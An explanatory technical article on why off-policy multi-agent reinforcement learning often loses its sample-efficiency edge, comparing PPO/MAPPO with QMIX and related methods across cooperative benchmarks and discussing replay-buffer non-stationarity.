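# Why Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning Often Fails When Several Agents Learn Together

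## On-policy and off-policy learning, with one learner and with several

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which changes as the agent learns. On-policy methods learn from data that the current policy has just produced. Off-policy methods can also learn from data that a different policy produced, often an older version of the same one, so they can use each piece of experience many times. With a single agent, this reuse usually means they need fewer interactions with the environment to reach a given level of skill.

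When several agents learn a cooperative task at once, the sample-efficiency advantage of off-policy learning often shrinks or disappears. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) compared PPO, an on-policy method, with leading off-policy methods on four cooperative benchmarks. PPO often matched or beat them with a similar number of samples.

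### One agent: values, targets and stored experience

The standard model of single-agent reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent observes the state s of the environment and takes action a with probability π(a | s), where π is its policy. The agent then receives a reward r and the environment moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The return is the sum of all rewards from that point on, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The agent tries to find a policy that maximizes the expected return.

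Two functions summarise how good a policy is. The state-value function V(s) is the expected return from following the policy from state s. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent that has the Q-function of the best policy can act optimally by picking the action with the largest Q-value in every state.

Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a Mars rover that has to bring samples back to base. A steep slope leads straight there, with equal chances of arriving (a reward of 10) and of being destroyed in a fall (−10), so the slope's value is 0. A longer route passes two sites, but the rover loses one point of reward for each day of travel and may get stuck. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the longer route has a value of 4.1, so the best policy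 takes it.

The rover does not have these numbers at the start and must estimate them from experience. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, does so with one update after each transition (s, a, r, s′):

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new state, and α is a step size. The reward plus the discounted estimate of what follows, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), is called the temporal-difference (TD) target. Suppose the rover sets out on the long route, loses 1 point and reaches the first site, where its highest estimate is 6.2. The target is −1 + 0.95 × 6.2 = 4.89. If the old estimate was 0 and α is 0.1, the new one is 0.489. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping.

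Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent actually takes next. Suppose the rover, exploring at random, turns back at the first site, and its estimate for turning back is only 2. Sarsa's target is then −1 + 0.95 × 2 = 0.9, while Q-learning's target stays at 4.89. Sarsa estimates the value of the policy the rover is following, including its random exploration, while Q-learning estimates the value of the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value, regardless of what the rover does.

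A video game has too many states for a table with one entry per state and action, so Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network in their deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned to play many Atari games from 2013 on. They also added a replay buffer and a target network, which recur in almost everything that follows. The replay buffer stores past transitions, typically a million of them. Consecutive moments of a game look much alike, so each training step draws a random batch from the buffer to break up that similarity. The target network is a copy of the Q-network that supplies the estimate inside the TD target. DQN refreshes the copy only occasionally, because otherwise each update would also shift the target that the Q-network is trained to match.

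The target can also look further ahead than one step. An n-step return adds up n observed rewards before it bootstraps. A λ-return blends all such lengths, and Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, compute it backwards from the end of a short stretch of play:

R(t) = r(t) + γ [ λ R(t+1) + (1 − λ) max Q(s(t+1), a′) ]

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, the network's estimate for the next state is 10, and the return computed from what actually happened next is 6. With λ = 0 the target is 10, the ordinary one-step target. With λ = 1 it is 6.4. With λ = 0.65, the setting that worked best for Gallici and colleagues on a set of ten Atari games, it is 7.66. Longer returns depend less on the network's estimates. But when the data are old, the extra rewards come from actions that the data-collecting policy chose, so the return partly reflects that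 policy. The learner must then either correct for the difference between that policy and its current one or accept the error.

### Policy gradients and PPO

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. A neural network outputs the action probabilities, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the rest. "Better than expected" is the advantage, which in its simplest form is

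A = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

If the agent expected a return of 5 from a state, and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state comes to 7, the advantage of the action it took is +2. Subtracting the state value, which is the return the agent expected anyway, reduces noise in the learning signal. The state-value function is not used to choose actions. Practical versions average advantages over several horizons, much as a λ-return averages returns.

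A plain policy-gradient update is valid only for the policy that produced the data, so the learner uses each batch once and throws it away. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, squeezes several updates out of a batch. For every recorded action it computes an importance ratio ρ, the probability of the action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. It then maximises the average of

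min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where the clip function confines ρ to a band around 1, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose an action had probability 0.2 when the agent took it, and its advantage is 2. Once updates have raised the probability to 0.3, ρ is 1.5. The unclipped term is 3 and the clipped term 2.4, so the objective is 2.4, and it stays there however much further the probability climbs. The incentive to push has gone. If the advantage were −2 instead, the minimum would pick the unclipped −3, and the gradient would still pull the probability back down. Clipping thus removes the reward for moving far from the old policy and leaves mistakes correctable. After a few passes over the batch, PPO discards it and collects a new one.

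### What "off-policy" covers

A method is off-policy if the behaviour policy, which generates the data, may differ from the target policy, which the method evaluates or tries to improve. This definition does not restrict the age of the data or the form of the TD target. In practice, however, people associate the term with algorithms like DQN, which combines three separable properties: it trains on another policy's data, keeps old data for a long time, and bootstraps from a maximum over actions.

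| Method | Trains on another policy's data | Keeps old data for a long time | Bootstraps from a maximum over actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Yes | Yes, typically a million transitions | Yes |
| PPO | Slightly, within each batch; clipped ratios limit the mismatch | No | No, it uses a state-value function |
| Replay-free Q-learning (PQN) | Yes: an exploring policy acts, and training targets the greedy one | No | Yes |

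PPO is not purely on-policy, despite its reputation. After the first gradient step on a batch, the policy being trained differs from the one that collected the data, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that PPO technically relies on off-policy corrections. They distinguish it from off-policy methods because it has no replay buffer holding samples from the whole of training.

PQN, the "parallelised Q-network" of Gallici and colleagues, is off-policy but learns from fresh data. It runs many copies of the environment at once and updates on the short stretches of play they have just produced, without a large replay buffer or a target network. It is off-policy because it acts with an ε-greedy policy, which picks a random action with probability ε, while the maximum in its learning target refers to the greedy policy. At the start of training ε is 1, so the network learns about greedy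 play from entirely random behaviour.

Let d(t) be the distribution of states and actions that the policy at time t would produce. Uniform samples from a buffer that holds the whole history come from the average of d(0), d(1) and so on up to the present, and the learner no longer uses most of those policies. PQN keeps the maximum over actions in its target, but its samples approximate only the latest d(t). Soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular off-policy method for robot control, keeps a replay buffer but has no maximum, because it takes the next action in its target from the current policy. A failure of "off-policy learning" may therefore come from stale data or from the maximum, and experiments that replace DQN-style training with PPO change both at once.

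### What reuse buys, and the deadly triad

Interacting with the environment often takes more resources than the rest of learning, and a stored transition can be reused with only some extra computation. According to Gallici and colleagues, DQN traditionally takes one gradient step per environment step. With batches of 32, each transition is then used in 32 updates on average. This number is the data reuse, and it is ten for PPO with ten passes over every batch.

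Repetition helps value learning in particular because one-step targets carry information backwards slowly. In a ten-step corridor with a reward at the end, the agent's first pass changes only the value estimate for the last step. The second pass changes the estimate for the step before it, and the reward affects the first step's estimate only on the tenth pass. A learner that uses each transition once has to walk the corridor ten times, while one with a replay buffer can walk it once and replay the stored transitions. Long λ-returns also reduce the number of passes needed, which is one reason PQN can manage without a buffer. Off-policy learning also lets the agent explore freely, or watch a human expert, and still learn about its target policy.

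Researchers have known since the 1990s that value estimates can grow without limit when learning combines function approximation (a network or other formula that shares parameters across states), bootstrapping and off-policy training. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named this combination the "deadly triad" in the field's standard textbook. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains the mechanism with a small example that goes back to John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy.

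Two states have estimated values w and 2w, where w is a single learned weight. The first state always leads to the second, and every reward is 0, so the correct weight is 0. If w starts at 10 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the target for the first state is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8. This is above the state's estimate of 10, so the update raises w. The second state's estimate rises twice as much, which makes the next target higher still. With a learning rate α of 0.1, each update to the first state multiplies w by 1.098, and after a hundred updates w is about 115,000.

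On-policy data would prevent this. An agent that reaches the second state also has to leave it, and if the episode ends there with a reward of 0, the update for that state lowers w by 0.4w, four times what the first update added. Off-policy data can lack that transition, for example because the behaviour policy always leaves the second state by an action that the target policy would never take. The divergence also requires function approximation and bootstrapping. If each state had its own table entry, raising one value would not change the other, and if the learner used complete observed returns instead of bootstrapped targets, it would update toward the observed zeros.

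According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a learner can safely combine any two members of the triad. The survey contrasts Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, which bootstrapped with a neural network but trained on its own current play and succeeded, with Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample, which had all three members and diverged. The rule doesn't always hold for neural networks. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games, cites a case in which on-policy training also diverges. Gallici and colleagues derive a stability condition with one part for off-policy data and another for the network's nonlinearity, and using on-policy data addresses only the first.

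To test how often the triad does harm in practice, Van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 parameter settings per game and three runs of each. They clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 and any larger estimate was wrong. With the simplest Q-learning target, 61% of runs produced an estimate above 100 at some point, and estimates often exceeded a million. Yet no run diverged without bound, and most of the inflated values later fell back to a plausible size.

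Target networks and longer multi-step returns made such episodes much rarer, whereas replay that favoured surprising transitions over uniform draws made them more common. In the two-state example, however, a target network only slows the growth. Part of the inflation comes from the maximum, which tends to select actions whose values the network currently overestimates. DQN contains the whole triad and still learned to play Atari, so the triad alone cannot explain the trouble that off-policy methods have with teams.

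### Several agents

The usual model of a cooperative task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has a state s and n agents. Agent i receives its own observation oᵢ, which may cover only part of the state, and chooses an action aᵢ. The next state and the reward both depend on the joint action (a₁, …, aₙ). All the agents receive the same reward and try to maximise the same discounted return.

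One could treat the team as a single agent whose "action" is the joint action, and learn one joint Q-function with ordinary Q-learning. In a game with a common reward and a fully visible state, this is sound in principle, because a policy that is optimal for the combined agent is also optimal for the team. The problem is the number of joint actions. Albrecht and colleagues describe a foraging game in which three agents with six actions each have 6³ = 216 joint actions. Ten such agents would have more than 60 million. A DQN-style Q-network would need one output for each joint action, and the learner would have to take a maximum over all of them to compute each target.

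Partial observation is a second obstacle. If all the agents can see the whole state, each can run its own copy of the central policy, work out the best joint action and carry out its own part. Agents with different views of the state cannot do this. For example, a central policy might send whichever forager is closer to an apple, but a forager that cannot see its teammate cannot follow that rule.

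The alternative is independent learning, in which each agent runs a single-agent algorithm on its own observations, actions and rewards and treats the others as part of the environment. Each agent then has six actions to compare, however large the team. But the outcome of an agent's action depends on what its teammates do, and their policies change as they learn, so the environment each agent faces keeps changing. Because of this non-stationarity, Q-learning's convergence guarantee no longer applies.

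Most current cooperative methods fall between these two and use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, often in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use global information such as the full state and every agent's action. The finished policies take only local observations as input. Many implementations also use parameter sharing, in which agents with the same observation and action spaces share one network. Every agent's experience then trains that network, and the agents still behave differently because their observations differ. Yu and colleagues shared parameters in all their tasks except a communication task in which the agents had different roles.

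PPO needs almost no change to fit centralised training with decentralised execution. Its value function is used only in training, so it can take global information as input without breaking decentralised execution. Yu and colleagues call this version MAPPO (multi-agent PPO), and they call the version in which both the policy and the value function use only local observations IPPO (independent PPO). Neither value function takes an action as input, so neither has to estimate values for joint actions, whose number grows as agents are added.

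Q-learning is harder to centralise because the agents use its Q-values to choose actions. A centralised version needs a joint Q-function whose maximum the agents can find separately, each from its own observations. The usual approach is value factorisation, which builds the joint Q-function from one utility per agent. With one learner, old transitions in the replay buffer still accurately record how the environment responds to an action, but when several agents learn, each agent's environment includes its teammates, and the buffer records how they used to behave.

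## What the benchmark comparisons show

Until about 2020, most researchers expected off-policy methods to do better in cooperative tasks. Soft actor-critic had overtaken PPO in single-agent robot control, and Yu and colleagues cite a benchmark in which two off-policy methods, QMIX and MADDPG, clearly beat older multi-agent policy-gradient methods. The best-known industrial systems, such as AlphaStar for StarCraft II and OpenAI Five for Dota 2, mostly used on-policy learning. But their developers generated experience on tens of thousands of processor cores, so their success was not evidence that on-policy learning was sample-efficient.

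The off-policy methods VDN, QMIX and MADDPG recur in the comparisons. VDN and QMIX use value factorisation. VDN adds up the agents' utilities, while QMIX combines them with a neural network whose output never falls when one utility rises. With either method, each agent can find its part of the best joint action by picking its own highest-utility action. MADDPG trains a separate policy for each agent using a joint Q-function that takes every agent's action as input.

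### The test beds

The multi-agent particle environments (MPE) are simple two-dimensional worlds. In the "spread" task, a group of agents must cover as many landmarks as there are agents without colliding. In two other tasks, agents have to tell each other which landmark to go to.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) consists of small battles in StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, sees only what is within its sight range, and chooses among discrete actions such as moving and attacking. The game's built-in AI controls the enemy, and the usual score is the percentage of battles won. Many map names list the two armies. On 6h_vs_8z, for example, six hydralisks face eight zealots.

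Google Research Football includes short scenarios in which a few learning agents try to score against scripted opponents. Every player sees the full state of the game. Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who see everyone's cards except their own and must share information through a limited number of hints. A perfect score is 25 points. Multi-agent MuJoCo divides the joints of a simulated robot among several agents, which apply continuous forces instead of choosing from a list of actions. In the "Ant 2×4" version, two agents control four joints each.

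### PPO catches up

Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) reported the first strong result for PPO in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* They trained independent PPO (IPPO) on 16 SMAC maps, with light tuning for individual maps. After 10 million environment steps, its median win rate was 90% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 80% on corridor, where six zealots face 24 zerglings, and 60% on 6h_vs_8z. IPPO beat QMIX on all three difficult maps, although only QMIX had access to the full state during training. Yu and colleagues nevertheless judged IPPO's results in that study to be worse than QMIX's overall.

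Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also removed PPO's clipping. The unclipped version did poorly on all six maps tested, and lowering its learning rate did not make up for the missing clipping. Both versions learned from on-policy data, so that alone cannot explain IPPO's success.

The same paper lists MAPPO, the variant with a centralised value function, at 0% on corridor and about 9% on 6h_vs_8z. These figures came from another team's early implementation. Yu and colleagues later reported 100% and 88.3% for MAPPO on the same maps. The value function's input probably explains the difference. SMAC's standard global state omits agent-specific information, such as each agent's available actions, and Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO does worse on hard maps when its value function receives only that state. Their main results use an input that combines global and agent-specific information.

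Their study was also broader. They re-implemented QMIX and MADDPG and tuned each with a grid search (trying out combinations of settings) as large as the one for PPO. They ran ten random seeds (independent training runs) per method in the particle worlds, six in SMAC and football, and at least three in Hanabi. On SMAC, PPO and QMIX trained until they converged or reached 10 million steps. Training ran for 25 or 50 million steps in football and up to 10 billion in Hanabi.

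In the particle worlds, MAPPO performed about as well as QMIX on all three tasks and better than MADDPG on one. On SMAC, its median win rate was at least as high as QMIX's on all 23 maps, but the gap was under five percentage points on 16 of them. The gap exceeded 20 points on only two maps: 6h_vs_8z, where MAPPO won 88.3% of battles and QMIX 9.4%, and 27m_vs_30m, where MAPPO won 93.8% and QMIX 39.1%. On MMM2, another of the hardest maps, MAPPO won 90.6% and QMIX 87.5%.

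Some of these medians come from runs that differed widely. MAPPO's 84.4% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z has a standard deviation of 34 points, so at least one of the six runs must have ended far lower. QMIX scored 82.8% on that map with a standard deviation of about 5 points, so it was more dependable there.

The football results show the largest gaps, and also why QMIX should not stand for all off-policy methods:

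| Scenario | MAPPO | QMIX | CDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper | 88.0% | 8.1% | 76.6% |
| Counterattack (hard) | 77.4% | 3.2% | 58.4% |
| Corner | 65.5% | 16.1% | 3.8% |
| Pass and shoot | 94.9% | 8.1% | 94.2% |

CDS is also off-policy, but it adds a reward that encourages agents to behave differently from one another. MAPPO leads QMIX by 80 points in the first scenario but leads CDS by only 11, and it barely leads CDS in the pass-and-shoot scenario. MAPPO's results are still impressive because it had no such bonus, but much of QMIX's failure must have a cause that other off-policy methods can avoid.

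In two-player Hanabi, MAPPO averaged 23.89, VDN 23.83 and IPPO 24.00. With five players, MAPPO averaged 23.04, VDN 21.28 and IPPO 20.75. IPPO is on-policy like MAPPO, but it scored below VDN. This suggests that MAPPO's advantage in larger groups comes from its centralised value function, which receives each player's own cards during training. VDN did not have this information. Yu and colleagues took the VDN scores from an earlier paper instead of running the method themselves, so their equal-tuning rule does not cover this comparison.

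### How much depends on tuning

Tuning can close even the largest SMAC gap. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that several papers claimed to improve on QMIX while also changing implementation details. They applied such changes to QMIX itself. The table compares their results with those of Yu and colleagues on five of the hardest maps.

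| Map | QMIX, standard settings (Hu) | QMIX (Yu) | QMIX, general settings (Hu) | QMIX, tuned for each map (Hu) | MAPPO (Yu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6h_vs_8z | 0% | 9.4% | 84% | 93% | 88.3% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 56% | 39.1% | 100% | 100% | 93.8% |
| corridor | 0% | 84.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3% | 82.8% | 75% | 93% | 84.4% |
| MMM2 | 98% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% | 90.6% |

Hu and colleagues report the best median win rate over five runs, which overstates the performance of a method whose results fluctuate, while Yu and colleagues took the median of the last ten evaluations in each run. Differences of a few percentage points between their results therefore mean little, but the rise from 9% to 84% or more on 6h_vs_8z is far too large for the difference in measurement to explain.

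Several changes contributed:

- Hu and colleagues replaced the RMSProp optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, with Adam. On corridor this raised the win rate by 100 points when many copies of the game ran in parallel.
- They lengthened the period over which random exploration declines from 100,000 to 500,000 steps. This added 38 points on 6h_vs_8z, but a period of a million steps made learning collapse.
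- They used λ-returns instead of one-step targets. A moderate λ sped up learning, while λ = 0.9 harmed it.
- They widened the network layers from 64 to 256 units, which added 18 points on 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

The "general" settings came from a search on only two maps, 5m_vs_6m and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, so the good results on the other maps are not just a product of tuning on those same maps. The exception is 6h_vs_8z, the map with the most disputed gap. Hu and colleagues kept the longer exploration period there and used 100,000 steps on the other maps, so the 84% result on 6h_vs_8z still includes one map-specific choice.

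Yu and colleagues took care to give each method the same amount of tuning, but a grid of equal size can still leave out the settings that matter most to one method. The QMIX settings they name include the learning rate, the update rate of the target network and the network architecture, but not λ-returns or the exploration period, which made a large difference in the experiments of Hu and colleagues.

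MAPPO is also sensitive to implementation. When Yu and colleagues gave each agent its own networks instead of shared ones, MAPPO's win rate fell from 88.3% to 11.4% on 6h_vs_8z and from 90.6% to 13.0% on MMM2. Reusing each batch too often also hurt performance. A poorly configured MAPPO would have made off-policy learning look much better than it is.

On-policy training does not guarantee a good result either. In the same re-test, Hu and colleagues gave LICA, an on-policy method, a comparable search over its settings. It averaged 29.2% on the hard maps, while QMIX averaged 94.9%. These benchmarks are mostly evidence for well-configured PPO rather than for on-policy learning in general.

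### SMACv2 and the limits of the older benchmark

Many of the near-ties on SMAC are weak evidence of which method learns better, because the maps are too easy to tell the methods apart. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies that saw only the time step and their agent's identity, so they could only follow a fixed sequence of actions or a fixed distribution over them. On four maps, including 2s3z and bane_vs_bane, a MAPPO policy restricted in this way did as well as one with normal observations. At least one restricted policy learned to play well on every map except 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m.

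The armies and starting positions are the same in every battle on a SMAC map, so a memorised plan can work. SMACv2 randomises both, so agents have to react to what they see. It also changes the units' sight and attack ranges. Ellis and colleagues found that QMIX generally outperformed MAPPO on this harder benchmark and needed fewer samples, though it used more memory and computation.

*ACPO* (Matsunaga, Na and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a comparison of several methods on five SMACv2 maps, with five seeds each. QMIX's average return was higher on all five than that of HAPPO, a PPO variant that updates the agents one after another. The gap was widest on the map with ten zerg units against eleven, where QMIX scored 14.61 and HAPPO 10.77. The paper's own method, ACPPO, is a version of PPO in which each agent also estimates what the agents before it in a fixed order are likely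 to do. It scored higher than QMIX on three maps and lower on two, mostly by margins comparable to the uncertainty in the averages. *ACPO* describes it as the only on-policy algorithm tested that was competitive with QMIX, which implies that MAPPO was not.

In the same study, QMIX learned no meaningful behaviour in the Multi-Robot Warehouse, where robots must fetch requested shelves and receive a reward only when they deliver one. Matsunaga and colleagues note the same result in an earlier benchmark. PPO-based methods did learn to deliver shelves. Rewards are much rarer in the warehouse than in SMAC, where agents earn points for damaging and killing enemies as well as for winning.

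SMAC may also suit QMIX for a reason unrelated to replay. In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe SMAC as nearly monotonic. This means that an action that is good for one agent seldom becomes bad because of what its teammates do. QMIX's mixing network makes roughly the same assumption, so its strength on SMAC does not guarantee similar results on tasks where a move helps only if all agents make it together.

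*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) tested on-policy and off-policy methods on tasks without opponents, such as cooking together, pushing boxes and searching for food on a grid. Many algorithms that had set records on SMAC and football did worse than standard baselines on these tasks. Defeating scripted enemies apparently requires different skills from, for example, finding a food item and collecting it at exactly the same moment as a teammate.

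### Team size

Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Revisiting Cooperative Off-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that off-policy methods scale badly to larger teams because they must estimate the value of joint actions.

Li and colleagues ran the particle task "spread" with one to five agents. They compared two on-policy methods, MAPPO and MAA2C, with four off-policy ones: VDN, QMIX, MADDPG and MATD3. With up to three agents, the two groups achieved similar returns. With four or five, the off-policy methods fell well behind. VDN and QMIX, which use value factorisation, declined somewhat less than MADDPG and MATD3.

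This is a cleaner test of team size than comparing different SMAC maps, because the task stays the same. The result also fits the near-ties that Yu and colleagues found in the particle worlds, where two of the three tasks have only two agents. In Hanabi, MAPPO's lead over VDN likewise grows from 0.06 points with two or three players to 0.54 with four and 1.76 with five, though this may be partly because the two methods receive different information.

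On SMAC, however, team size predicts the gap poorly. In Yu and colleagues' results, QMIX trailed MAPPO by 79 points with six hydralisks but by only 14 points with 25 marines. Hu and colleagues' tuned QMIX won every battle with 27 marines. A large team makes the problem harder for off-policy methods in "spread", but these methods can still succeed with large teams, especially where the reward gives each agent frequent and fairly direct feedback.

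Li and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their own improvements to QMIX. On 15 SMACv2 maps, standard QMIX did poorly in many of the larger battles, such as 10 units against 11 and 20 against 23. A version that computes TD targets differently did better on every map. They attribute standard QMIX's weakness to errors in the estimated value of joint actions missing from the data.

### Continuous control

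Yu and colleagues used only benchmarks with discrete actions, and they list continuous control among the things they did not test. With a single agent, off-policy methods have been strongest in continuous control.

On multi-agent MuJoCo, Matsunaga and colleagues compared ACPPO with on-policy baselines, and compared ACTD3, an off-policy version of their method, with MADDPG and another off-policy baseline. They report a substantial difference in returns between the on-policy and off-policy experiments on the HalfCheetah robot. They do not state which group scored higher, but they attribute the difference to off-policy methods reusing past experience and making several updates per interaction, which implies that the off-policy methods did better.

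This is weak evidence about the cause. The two sets of experiments used different algorithms and network sizes, with two layers of 256 units for the on-policy methods and two of 128 for the off-policy ones. The paper mentions the discrepancy only for HalfCheetah, and the experiments were not designed to measure it. Still, the discrepancy agrees with single-agent results on the same family of robots, and no comparison described above shows PPO matching off-policy methods in this setting.

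### Final scores, samples and hours

The comparisons support different conclusions depending on whether "better" means a higher score at the end of training, fewer environment steps to reach a given score, or less time on a given machine.

The evidence for PPO is strongest on final scores in SMAC, football and Hanabi, although careful tuning lets QMIX match it on SMAC. Its sample efficiency is similar to that of the off-policy baselines overall, but looks more mixed against RODE, an off-policy method that assigns roles to agents. When Yu and colleagues stopped MAPPO at the smaller number of steps that RODE had used, it matched or beat RODE on 10 of 14 maps. On MMM2, however, MAPPO had reached a win rate of only 51.6%, compared with 89.8% for RODE, and it needed more experience to reach 90.6%. The RODE figures come from that method's original paper, so differences in tuning and implementation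 may also play a part here.

On SMACv2, QMIX scores higher and needs fewer samples. The Hanabi results provide almost no evidence about sample efficiency in the ordinary sense, because a training budget of up to 10 billion steps is practical only in a very fast simulator.

Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that multi-agent studies often leave out training times. The reported times depend heavily on how a method collects data. With eight copies of the game running in parallel, Hu and colleagues could gather 10 million QMIX samples within nine hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card. Running fewer copies gave better scores for the same number of samples, because the learner updated its networks more often, but training took longer. Hu and colleagues recommend fewer copies when samples are hard to collect, as with real robots, and more copies otherwise.

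Training times also differ widely among on-policy methods. In the warehouse task with 12 robots, Matsunaga and colleagues trained MAPPO in 16 hours and ACPPO in 23 on a single graphics card. HAPPO took 82 hours, largely because it updates one agent at a time.

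## Stored experience goes out of date when the other agents change

One proposed reason off-policy learning loses its advantage in teams is that the replay buffer becomes misleading as teammates change their behavior. An agent that learns from old transitions partly learns to work with its teammates as they used to behave.

### One agent's Bellman equation

The Bellman equation defines the value of an action by the reward it brings and the value of what follows. For a single learner, the Q-function of the best policy satisfies

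Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to s′, and the sum runs over all next states. The agent's policy appears in neither r nor P, so a transition from a million steps ago is as good a sample of the environment as a new one.

In a team, the outcome also depends on the teammates. Let a₋ᵢ stand for the actions of everyone except agent i, and π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) for the probability that the teammates choose them, which is the product of their individual action probabilities. For a fully visible state, Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give agent i's equation in essentially this form:

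Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) [ r(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) max Qᵢ(s′, aᵢ′) ]

The outer sum runs over the teammates' possible actions and the inner one over next states. The functions r and P are the rules of the environment and stay fixed, but π₋ᵢ changes whenever a teammate learns. Agent i controls only its own action, so from its perspective the probability of reaching s′ is Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ). Non-stationarity here means that this probability and the expected reward shift during training.

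An independent Q-learner stores each transition as (s, aᵢ, r, s′). The reward and next state depended partly on actions the teammates drew from their old policies, but the record contains neither those actions nor the policies. When the learner trains on random samples from the buffer, it in effect solves the equation above with π₋ᵢ replaced by a mixture of the teammates' past policies.

Learners without a replay buffer also face changing partners and opponents. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with repeated rock-paper-scissors. If one player favours paper, the other learns to play scissors, the first player adapts to that, and the cycle may continue indefinitely. A replay buffer delays this adaptation, because each player also adapts to moves that the other has already given up.

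### A matching game

Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. The game lasts one step, so an action's value is its expected reward. Early in training, the teammate chose A 90% of the time. Now it chooses B 90% of the time, so the true values are 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B.

Half of the agent's buffer comes from the early period and half from the present. In the old half, action A earned 0.9 on average and action B earned 0.1. In the new half, the averages are reversed. The learner pools the two halves and values both actions at 0.5, so it has no basis for choosing between them, and collecting more data in the same proportions would not help.

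Importance weights can correct the estimates. Each old transition gets a weight equal to the probability of the teammate's recorded action under its current policy, divided by the probability under its old one. If the teammate chose A, the weight is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. If it chose B, the weight is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The average weighted reward in the old data is now 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1 for A and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 for B, which are the correct values.

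Weighting increases the variance. A weighted reward for B is 9 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 7.29, compared with 0.09 for a reward from the current teammate. It takes 81 old transitions to match the precision of one new one. With only ten old transitions, there is a 35% chance that the teammate never chose B, which makes the estimate 0, and a 26% chance that it chose B at least twice, which makes the estimate 1.8 or more, although the actual reward never exceeds 1.

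Extra teammates make this much worse because their weights are multiplied together. If four teammates had all reversed their habits this way, the combined weights would range from 1/6,561 to 6,561.

### Importance weights and fingerprints in StarCraft

Foerster and colleagues applied this correction to deep Q-learning. Along with each transition, their agents stored the probability of the teammates' actions at the time of collection. The loss is the usual squared error between the TD target y and the Q-value, with the weight in front:

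L = Σ [ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) now / π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) at collection ] × ( y − Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) )²

The sum runs over the sampled batch. The agent's own policy needs no weight, because its action is an input to Qᵢ and the target maximizes over the agent's next actions.

When agents see only part of the state, the correction is approximate. Agent i must infer the hidden state from its own history, and the probability of each hidden state depends on how its teammates have behaved. The weight corrects the probability of the teammates' latest actions but not this inference.

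To limit the variance, Foerster and colleagues restricted the weights to between 0.01 and 2. They also took the (n − 1)th root of each weight, where n is the number of agents, and divided by a running average. These steps bring back some bias. In the matching game, the upper limit would reduce the weight of 9 to 2, and minimising the weighted loss over the mixed buffer would give 0.15 for A and 0.85 for B.

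Foerster and colleagues' other remedy is called the fingerprint. The learning problem would be stationary again if the Q-function took the teammates' policies as input, but those policies are neural networks with far too many parameters. However, the Q-function only has to tell apart the policies that produced the data in the buffer, and these form a single sequence over training. The fingerprint therefore adds just two numbers to each observation: the training iteration and the exploration rate ε at the time of collection.

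In the matching game, a learner with a fingerprint can value B at 0.1 "then" and 0.9 "now", and it acts on the value for "now". No transition receives a weight near zero, so the network can still learn from old data about whatever has not changed, such as how the environment works. This depends on the network generalising sensibly across training time. Once the policies have settled, the network also has to learn that many different fingerprints correspond to the same value.

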